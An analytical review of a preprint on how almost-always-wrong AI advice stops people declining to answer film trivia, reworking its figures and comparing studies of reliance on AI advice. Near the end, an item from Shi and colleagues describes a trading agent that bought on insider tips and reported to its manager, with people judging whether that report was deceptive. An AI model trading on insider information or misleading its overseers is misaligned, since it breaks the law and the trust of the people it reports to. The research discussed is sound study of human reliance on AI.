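| Accuracy: 27% to 9% | Studies 2 to 4 combined, without stakes |
| Confidence: 30% to 76% | Study 2, without stakes |

Study 1b had the largest drop in declining of the five experiments. In the conditions without stakes, the simple average across all five fell from 33% to 3%. Only Study 2 measured all three outcomes in the same people. Declining fell there from 17% to 1% and correctness from 28% to 10%, while confidence rose from 30 to 76. The 44% figure makes the contrast look larger, but the AI groups almost never declined in any of the five experiments.

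The Next Web also mixed studies when it reported that money raised willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%, still far below 44%. The 3% and the 44% are from Study 1b, which had no stakes, and the 8% is from the AI group that played for money in Study 3. Within Study 3, participants with the AI declined to answer 2% of the time without money and 8% with it, while the control group that played for money declined 41% of the time. The effect of money is therefore slightly larger than reported, at 6 points instead of 5, but the AI and control groups that played for money still differ by 33 points.

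The preprint's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", while its discussion says that it was about two and a half times as high. Both fit Study 2, where the AI group's average confidence was 1.95 times the control group's with stakes and 2.6 times without stakes.

The abstract pairs the finding that confidence "nearly doubled" with the finding that people were right about a third as often. The second finding holds only without stakes, and in that condition confidence was two and a half times as high. Capraro also used the lower figure, telling reporters that people "were twice as confident". The Next Web put it in its headline, which understates the rise from 30% to 76% given in the article.

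## What advice that is wrong by design can and cannot show

Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice to rule out the explanation that people stop saying "I don't know" because they sensibly defer to a more reliable source. Their argument has four steps, and the conclusion depends on the third, which they don't state.

1. The advice was nearly always wrong.
2. Following it therefore didn't help people answer correctly.
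3. Leaving a question to an AI is sensible only if it helps.
4. So the people who stopped declining were not delegating sensibly.

The first two steps hold. Only one or two of the 18 recorded replies would have earned a point as written, and correctness fell in all three experiments that measured it. The third step is weak because it relies on judging a decision by its result. Whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person had reason to believe at the time. A traveller who misses a train because the station clock is slow still had good reason to trust the clock. Participants had no way of seeing how the AI usually did on these questions.

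The preprint's wording is narrower than the fourth step. Marcoccia and colleagues rule out "sensible delegation to a reliable tool", which is true almost by definition, since the tool wasn't reliable. But they also say that the drop reveals a tendency to defer to AI output, and they suggest that the willingness to say "I don't know" may be one of the first things people lose when they use AI. The Next Web repeated the argument without mentioning what participants could have known about the AI.

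Two people might read the AI's wrong advice that Asenath has a pet falcon and both type "falcon". One trusts the AI because chatbots have usually given her correct answers, and the other copies whatever is on the screen. The wrong advice lowers both their scores, but it can't show which kind of person took part because both behave the same way. To find that out, the researchers would have to give people a reason to doubt some of the advice and see who responds to it.

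Researchers often define good reliance on AI as following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, quotes a definition based on people's "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on the difference. When nearly all the advice is wrong, a study can barely test this ability. In the film study, someone who rejected all AI advice out of dislike would appear to have excellent judgment.

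### What people had reason to expect from an AI

By the summer of 2026, people had fairly good reason to expect a correct answer from AI to a short factual question. Oumi, an AI startup, used 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. According to Search Engine Land, their accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model.

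Google disputes these figures. It told reporters that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. Particle's *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* gives a less favourable number second-hand, from an internal Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, which would still make it right in nearly three cases out of four.

The film questions were chosen to be harder than this, but they weren't harder for every AI. In the researchers' check, 13 of the 18 replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were acceptable, or 72% (the preprint doesn't give this percentage). The AI group's average confidence of 76 without stakes is therefore about right for someone who mistakenly assumes that the AI in the survey is as good as the ones she uses at home.

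Only about one in three people, however, consider AI-generated health advice somewhat or very reliable, according to University of Pennsylvania research cited in The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026). Although health is a more worrying subject than cartoon turtles, some participants must have had doubts about chatbots in general. One would expect them to keep declining, but hardly anyone did.

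Copying the AI's answer is weak evidence that people believe it when nothing is at stake, because even those who doubt it lose nothing by copying. Stakes gave doubters a reason to decline, since they could expect to gain by answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. Yet in Studies 3 and 4, people with AI access declined only about a fifth as often as the control group. Either most of those who would otherwise have declined thought the AI was more likely right than wrong, or they didn't think about the odds at all.

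The trust was also more reasonable if it came from experience than if it came from polished wording. Even experience may be a poor guide here, because people who try to check an answer often can't. The Decoder reports that in Oumi's test of Gemini 3, the linked sources didn't confirm 56% of the correct answers. As for wording, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that chatbots encourage people to assume that polished answers are correct. The film study can't separate trust based on experience from trust based on wording, because all the recorded advice was equally fluent.

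### Two replies to this objection

The best reply is that people followed the wrong advice on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Someone who delegates sensibly should hand over only the questions she can't answer. But whether it was sensible to hand over a question depends on how sure she was of her own answer.

Suppose a woman is 60% sure that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white and red, and she believes that AIs are right about such things 75% of the time. If her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, there are four possibilities before she reads the advice:

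| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 45% | 15% |
| She is wrong | 30% | 10% |

Then the AI tells her that the uniform is bright yellow. Their answers differ, so the 45% chance that both are right drops out. Of the remaining 55 points, 30 are cases where only the AI is right and 15 are cases where only she is. The AI's answer now has a 55% chance of being right and hers has 27%, so her best choice is to type "yellow", even though she knew the answer. She should keep her own answer only if she was surer of it than of the AI, which here means more than 75% sure.

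Displaced answers reflect badly on the participants only if people gave up answers they were very sure of. Study 2 collected some evidence on this that the preprint doesn't report. Control participants rated their confidence after every question, so anyone with the data could check how sure they were of their correct answers. If those ratings were mostly 90 or above, it would be hard to attribute the displaced answers to reasonable trust in the AI. If they were mostly around 50, many of the displaced answers were hunches or lucky guesses that a sensible person might well have dropped.

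The second reply is that people relied on the AI less when money was at stake. In the example above, the woman should type "yellow" whether she plays for ten cents or for nothing. A participant who copies the AI for free but uses her own answer when a mistake costs money evidently didn't believe the AI more than herself, so the objection fails for people like her. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this result to older research on automated aids, in which people held accountable for accuracy accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

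There weren't many such people, though. Financial stakes restored only a little over a third of the lost correctness in Studies 3 and 4, and in Study 2 the AI group was still 73.5% confident on average when it played for money. People who keep following advice when mistakes cost them money may simply believe it. Wanting to be right doesn't seem to be enough in more serious settings either. In UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, researcher Colin Holbrook says that people overtrusted an unreliable AI although they genuinely wanted to avoid harming innocent people.

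Taken together, the two replies show that some of the copying was careless. They don't show that most of it was.

No published critique of the study seems to make the full objection that trusting the AI was reasonable. A blog post, Birchtree's *Validate those AI answers, people*, comes closest. It points out that the researchers picked both a model and questions that would produce wrong answers, so the study tests whether people trust an AI when it is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Shaw and Nave, the Wharton researchers who coined "cognitive surrender", concede that such surrender is "not inherently irrational", according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Participants in their own research accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time. A person can catch faulty reasoning by thinking it through, but someone who hasn't seen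 *Momo* can't work out the turtle's colour that way. In the film study, failing to catch an error is therefore weaker evidence of a lapse in thinking than it is in Shaw and Nave's research.

### Asking the AI as a way of admitting ignorance

An older experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko asked people whether they knew the answers to general knowledge questions, such as the capital of France. In *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, Risko writes that people with Internet access were less willing to say they knew. The effect was small. Among about 100 participants, those with access were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know (Fortune, 2015).

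The two results are compatible because the researchers recorded "I don't know" at different points. In the 2015 experiment, people said it first and then had to look up the answer. In the film study, people could consult the AI first, and only what they typed afterwards counted.

Someone who presses a button to ask an AI a question about a film, such as what pet Asenath has, is usually admitting that they aren't sure. In Study 2 without stakes, people with AI access asked the AI on 91% of the questions, while the control group declined to answer 17%. By that measure, the AI group admitted uncertainty far more often than the control group. Some people probably pressed the button out of curiosity or to save effort, so 91% overstates how often they didn't know the answer. Even so, it is hard to conclude that people who asked for help so often had stopped recognising the limits of their knowledge.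 They were almost never willing to stay undecided after reading an answer, however.

Study 4 had no button, so this reading doesn't apply there. Before reading the advice, people may have noticed that they didn't know the answer, but the study didn't record this.

### More certainty or a lower threshold

Advice could make people answer rather than decline by making them more certain or by lowering the certainty they require. Marcoccia and colleagues favour the lower threshold, which they think would both make people decline less often and inflate their confidence. But a lower threshold wouldn't inflate confidence, as a small example shows.

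Suppose ten people are asked what Monica drives. Without advice, their certainty is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 out of 100. Each person answers if their certainty is at least 30, so five answer and five decline.

They then receive advice. In the first version, the advice doesn't change their certainty but lowers the threshold to 10. In the second, the threshold stays at 30, but the advice raises the certainty of eight of them to 75. The person at 80 stays there, and the person at 5 doesn't move because they distrust chatbots.

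| | No advice | Lower threshold | More certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| People who decline | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average certainty, all ten people | 33.5 | 33.5 | 68.5 |
| Average certainty, those who answer | 52 | 37 | 76 |

The number of people who decline falls from five to one in both versions, so it can't be used to distinguish them. But average certainty rises only in the second version. It also rose in Study 2, so a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation.

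Other studies also suggest that advice makes people more certain. In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to plan events, such as a camping trip, with or without AI advice. The people who received advice became more confident in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss the gap. The film preprint itself cites research showing a similar effect on certainty, in which searching the Internet makes people overrate how well they can explain things.

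None of this shows that the threshold stayed the same. If the threshold in the last column of the table also fell to 10, still only one person would decline, because nobody's certainty lies between 10 and 30. Once advice has pushed nearly everyone far above the threshold, a change in the threshold can't be detected from how many people decline.

A change in the threshold could be visible in the answers people weren't sure of. If, at a certainty between 20 and 30, people in the control group declined half the time and people with AI access declined a tenth of the time, the threshold would have to differ, because certainty is the same in both groups. Study 2 has the data for a rough version of this comparison, though people rated their certainty only after they had answered or declined. A new experiment could also use hedged advice, such as "possibly a Fiat 500, but I'm not sure". This should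 raise certainty only a little and leave many people near the threshold, where a change would show.

How to reduce the effect depends on why it happens. If advice makes people too certain, they need better information about how reliable it is. That information may not help much if advice instead lowers their threshold for answering, because they already know they are unsure and answer anyway.

### The same wrong answers from another source

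The study compares getting an answer from an AI with getting no answer. If people declined to answer less often when they had the AI's answer, the cause could be the AI or simply having an answer to copy. For comparison, Birchtree asks for a similar experiment in which people read inaccurate blog posts written by humans.

Researchers could easily test this with the existing materials by showing everyone the same 18 texts but describing them as coming from an AI, a previous participant or a website. If "a previous participant says it was a falcon" reduced declining as much as the same answer attributed to an AI, the finding would be about ready-made answers, and AI would matter mainly because it supplies so many of them. If the AI label had a much larger effect, people's view of AI would be part of the explanation.

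The experiment in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) suggests that an AI label isn't especially persuasive. People judged comments, some of which contained faulty arguments, and the researchers varied the stated author. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for comments labelled as AI. Confidence didn't differ significantly between labels. Judging an argument is a different task from recalling a film, but the result makes it quite possible that wrong film answers from a person would have misled participants at least as much as wrong answers from an AI.

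A search engine is a harder comparison, because it differs from a chatbot in how it presents answers as well as in name. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives one decisive answer, while a search might turn up conflicting sources that make people pause. Researchers could test the two differences separately. One group would see a single recorded answer labelled as the top search result. Another would see all three recorded answers at once, for example that the pirate ship has a boar, a crocodile or a wolf on its bow. If people in the second group went back to saying "I don't know", the problem would be largely that people see one answer without the alternatives. That would also suggest that an assistant could help by generating several answers and showing users when they conflict.

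Another study, described by the Oxford Internet Institute, compared medical decisions made by people who used chatbots with those made by people who relied on traditional methods, such as online searches or their own judgment. The chatbot users decided no better. A film study with a search group would need questions for which the search results are also wrong, and such questions may be hard to find now that much of the information about the six films is online.

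### A warning about errors

The most direct test of the objection from reasonable trust would be to tell one group at the start how bad the advice is. People who would have relied on the AI because they thought it was reliable should then ignore it, and those without an answer of their own should decline about as often as the control group, which declined 32% of the time in Study 3 without stakes. If declining stayed near the AI group's 2%, reasonable trust could not be the explanation. With 200 people per group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so even a rate of 17% would be easy to distinguish from both 2% and 32%.

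The warning would have to be specific. The Decoder notes that Google already tells users that its AI responses may include mistakes, and most people have probably learned to skip such notices. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants read that AI systems "can make mistakes" and that they should consider checking important information, but those who relied on the advice still failed to check it properly. Every participant saw the notice, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. A better design would include one group with no warning, one with a general warning and one with a specific warning.

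Participants may take a specific warning as an instruction to ignore the AI. Letting them discover the AI's errors themselves would avoid this. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, describes an experiment in which people trusted an AI less and less as its advice got worse, and their trust didn't fully recover when the advice improved. In a film study, researchers could show the correct answer after each of the first six questions and then count how often people declined the next six. People who had trusted the AI for good reasons should stop trusting it after a few failures.

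### How this differs from the usual advice experiment

Marcoccia and colleagues find their participants' deference striking because people usually give advice too little weight. They cite a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal for the finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even though averaging the two opinions would be more accurate.

That figure comes from experiments in which people first give an answer, often a number, then see the advice and can revise. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears 160 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 60 sweets towards the advice, giving it a weight of one third. If the two guesses are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cuts the expected squared error in half. Moving only a third of the way cuts it to five ninths, which is 11% more error than averaging leaves,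 so people lose a little accuracy by giving the advice so little weight.

The film study differs from this research in at least three ways. Its participants didn't commit to an answer first, so they had no earlier answer to defend. They also couldn't compromise, because there is no answer partway between "cat" and "falcon". Finally, many of them had no answer of their own. If someone who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* follows the AI completely, that doesn't contradict the older research, because she had no opinion to give too much weight.

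The contrast applies better to people who had an answer and dropped it. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, published by the University of Milano-Bicocca, where Capraro works, summarises a study of this stubbornness, in which people took too little account of how good their advisers were. They seemed to accept that an adviser knew more on average, but not that this applied to the case in front of them. If film participants had been equally stubborn, the advice should have displaced few correct answers, but it displaced at least 62% of them, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

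AI advice doesn't always override the judgment of people who have a view of their own. In a study of radiologists described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. Seeing its assessments moved the radiologists towards the AI's view but didn't make them more accurate on average. Each radiologist had a scan to look at and years of practice reading scans, while most of the film participants had, at best, a memory of having once seen the film.

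## Experiments that also include correct advice

A study in which the AI is almost always wrong can measure what people lose by relying on it, but not what they would gain from good advice. It therefore can't show whether access to AI helps or harms people overall, or whether they can tell good advice from bad. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show how often people would decline if the advice were usually right.

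*EduPanel* (2026) studied an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts checked the AI's judgements, some of which contained planted errors. Including correct judgements as well made it possible to measure whether the experts could tell the two apart. They partly could, objecting to 44% of the errors but only 10% of the correct judgements. They made little use of this ability when revising their own ratings, changing 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

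### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the AI's advice was correct. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's attempt at one reasoning puzzle. Each of the seven puzzles has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

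Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could chat as much as they liked and typed their own answers.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no AI. The others opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

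| Puzzles solved | No AI | Correct advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14 (the abstract gives 15). These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so they measure the effect of having advice available, as the access effect does in the film study.

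People with AI access also rated their overall confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the AI at least twice under this time limit, accuracy was 71% with correct advice and 12% with wrong advice.

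The third experiment, with 450 people, most resembles the film studies with stakes. One group earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the AI, they rejected 42% of its wrong advice, compared with 20% in the group without incentives or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, 92% compared with 88%. The gap between how often people followed correct and wrong advice was therefore about 35 points with incentives and feedback, and about 8 without them. In the film study, people who played for money also relied on the AI less, but there was too little correct advice to check whether they were rejecting advice indiscriminately.

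Participants received incentives and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The film study paid for accuracy but describes no feedback, and the money had a modest effect. That may mean feedback caused much of the improvement in the puzzles, but the tasks are too different to be sure. The payment rules also differed. Shaw and Nave's participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, so they had no financial reason to decline to answer.

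In this experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their average rating was 82 when the AI was available and 78 on the one puzzle each person had to solve without it. Confidence was about the same whether the available advice was right or wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer. The 14-point fall counts only lost correct answers, so it leaves out any cases where someone copied a wrong answer but would otherwise have said "I don't know".

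### How often the AI has to be right

An AI adviser breaks even when the gains from its correct answers equal the losses from its wrong ones. According to Shaw and Nave's abstract, correct advice adds 25 points and wrong advice costs 15. If the AI is right in a share *r* of cases, access changes accuracy by 25*r* − 15(1 − *r*) points on average. This is zero when *r* is 15/40, or 37.5%. (The paper doesn't include this calculation. The more exact figures in the table give 36%.)

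An AI that is wrong more often than right could still raise the average score, because people did poorly on these puzzles on their own. If it were right 90% of the time, access would add about 21 points. This assumes that people use the AI in the same way however reliable it is. If they knew it was that reliable, they would probably consult it more, which would increase both the gains and the losses.

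The break-even point also depends on how well people do without help. In the third experiment, it was 31% without incentives and feedback and 53% with them, mainly because the second group solved far more puzzles alone. The difference could be due to chance, because each person tried only one puzzle without the AI.

In the film study, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% when the AI was almost never right. Estimating the effect of an ordinary AI also requires knowing how well people do with correct advice. If they followed it as readily as they followed the wrong advice and got 90% of the questions right, correct advice would raise accuracy by about 63 points, while wrong advice lowered it by 18. The AI would then need to be right only 23% of the time to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

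In the researchers' check, 72% of the replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were acceptable. With advice of that quality, the participants in this example would get about 68% of the questions right, compared with 27% without AI. The 90% is invented, but the example shows that AI access can look harmful or very helpful depending on which model the researchers choose, even if participants behave in exactly the same way.

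When people can decline to answer, counting only correct answers makes the break-even point look low. For the participants in Study 3 who played for money, under the same 90% assumption, the break-even point is 15% when counting correct answers but 39% when counting the money they won and lost. It is higher for money because many of the wrong answers replaced an "I don't know" that would have cost nothing.

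AI does help with some real tasks. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases in which a court could rule against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and shortened the review. Like the film result, this one depends on the assistant and the task, so it isn't a general estimate.

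### Planted errors and natural errors

Shaw and Nave planted errors in the AI's advice, while Step 3.5 Flash's errors occurred naturally. Planting errors lets researchers randomly assign right or wrong advice on the same puzzle, so differences in accuracy can't be due to some puzzles being harder. When errors occur naturally, right and wrong advice mostly appear on different questions.

However, a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one a model would make. The errors in the puzzles were probably hard to notice, because the chatbot recommended an answer that many people already had in mind. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of checking AI-written drafts, warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Its reviews corrected 89% of the planted figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error. A planned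 comparison with natural errors failed because the model that wrote the drafts made none in 140 briefs.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors on a much larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Sampura Research led the study, and the co-authors include researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. The team collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people on Prolific. Some questions were factual, while others asked, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the team used their most common answer.

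Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with a reason for each. In a third condition, Gemini 3 Flash broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Type of help | Accuracy on all questions | Where the model alone was wrong | Where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Claude | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
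| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Claude alone was right on about 65% of the questions. A gain of 7.3 points on those questions added 4.8 points to the overall score, while a loss of 16.1 points on the remaining 35% subtracted 5.6. The average alone would not show that people with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

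The break-even points, again calculated from the paper's figures, are 69% for Claude's help and 56% for Gemini's, well above the 37.5% for the puzzles. One reason is that people working alone already got about 76% of the questions Claude got right, so its correct advice could improve their scores less. An AI's own errors often fall on questions that people also find hard. Shaw and Nave's random assignment removes this link, so their figures may overstate how much an AI that makes its own mistakes helps people.

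Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. They collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Saying that people "caught" 20.6% of the AI's errors is also slightly imprecise, because the errors come from a separate run of the model, not from the advice each person saw. For two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web in that run but not when it was helping people.

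One result from Shi and colleagues bears on the idea that people would doubt an AI more if they saw several of its answers at once. When people picked from a list where Claude's preferred answer was wrong but another was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time in a task that asked which of two chatbot replies was better. They weren't told which answer Claude preferred, though its reasons may have given this away. Shi and colleagues report no measure of declining to answer, so seeing several answers might still make people more willing to say "I don't know".

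### Why advice lowered confidence in another experiment

An experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026, seems to contradict the rise in confidence that the film study found. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes how Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School designed it. After a short conversation with another person, participants decided how much money to give that person. They then predicted how much the person had given them and rated their confidence in that prediction.

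Participants then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had set it above or below each person's own prediction. Participants made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. Their confidence fell, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice.

These participants all had their own answer before they saw the advice, and the advice always contradicted it. In the film study, many people had no answer to contradict. Suppose one person has no idea what colour the football uniform is and rates her confidence at 10, while another remembers white and red and rates hers at 70. Both then read that the uniform is yellow. The first accepts this and her confidence rises to 75, while the second keeps her answer but her confidence drops to 55. Average confidence rises from 40 to 65, even though the conflict made the second person less sure.

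Marcoccia and colleagues find the rise in confidence notable because conflicting information normally makes people less sure. But they can't tell how many participants experienced a conflict, because they recorded no answers before the advice. In the money experiment, confidence fell most among people who rejected the advice, and the film study probably had few such people.

The subject of the advice may matter too. Participants in the money experiment had talked to the person whose behaviour they were predicting, so they had some reason to trust their own judgement over an AI's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* cites research in which people relied more on AI in areas where they knew little. Most participants would know little about the pet of a character in a cartoon they had never seen.

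Soleimanof and Neufeld compared the same people before and after advice, while Marcoccia and colleagues compared people with and without access to it. According to Salvador, every group in the money experiment received advice. Some of the fall might therefore have happened without the advice, for example because being asked a second time made people doubt their first prediction.

A person can also follow advice while becoming less sure. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a trading agent reported to its manager on a purchase it had made after receiving insider tips. Three people working alone correctly judged that the report was not deceptive, with confidence ratings of 75, 75 and 50 out of 100. Three others saw Claude's suggestions, including an argument that the report was deceptive. All three judged it deceptive, with ratings of 50, 25 and 50. Six people's answers to one hand-picked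 question are weak evidence, but a film study could check how common this is by recording confidence for each answer.

### The missing group

No published experiment seems to have measured how often people decline to answer when an AI's advice is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied advice of this kind, but their results concern accuracy rather than declining to answer. In their two studies, people judged a model's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. None of the methods they tested for helping people judge had an overall advantage, though in the first study, showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

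Adding the missing group to the film study would be fairly easy. For each question, the researchers could write correct advice in the same style as the recorded advice, such as "Asenath has a grey-brown cat named Akia". One group would get correct advice on five of the six questions and another on only one, with the questions chosen at random. The correct advice would be planted, but if the researchers used real answers from a better model instead, people might respond to differences in style rather than accuracy.

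The two groups would probably decline about equally rarely, because people who haven't seen the films can't tell the good adviser from the bad one. Equal rates would show that people decline less often whether or not the advice is wrong, but not that they had stopped using their judgement. The correct answers would still be useful because they would provide a measurement to replace the invented 90% in the break-even calculation.

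Comparing how often the two groups decline would be more informative if both got feedback after each question. People who respond to reliability should then decline more often with the bad adviser than with the good one.
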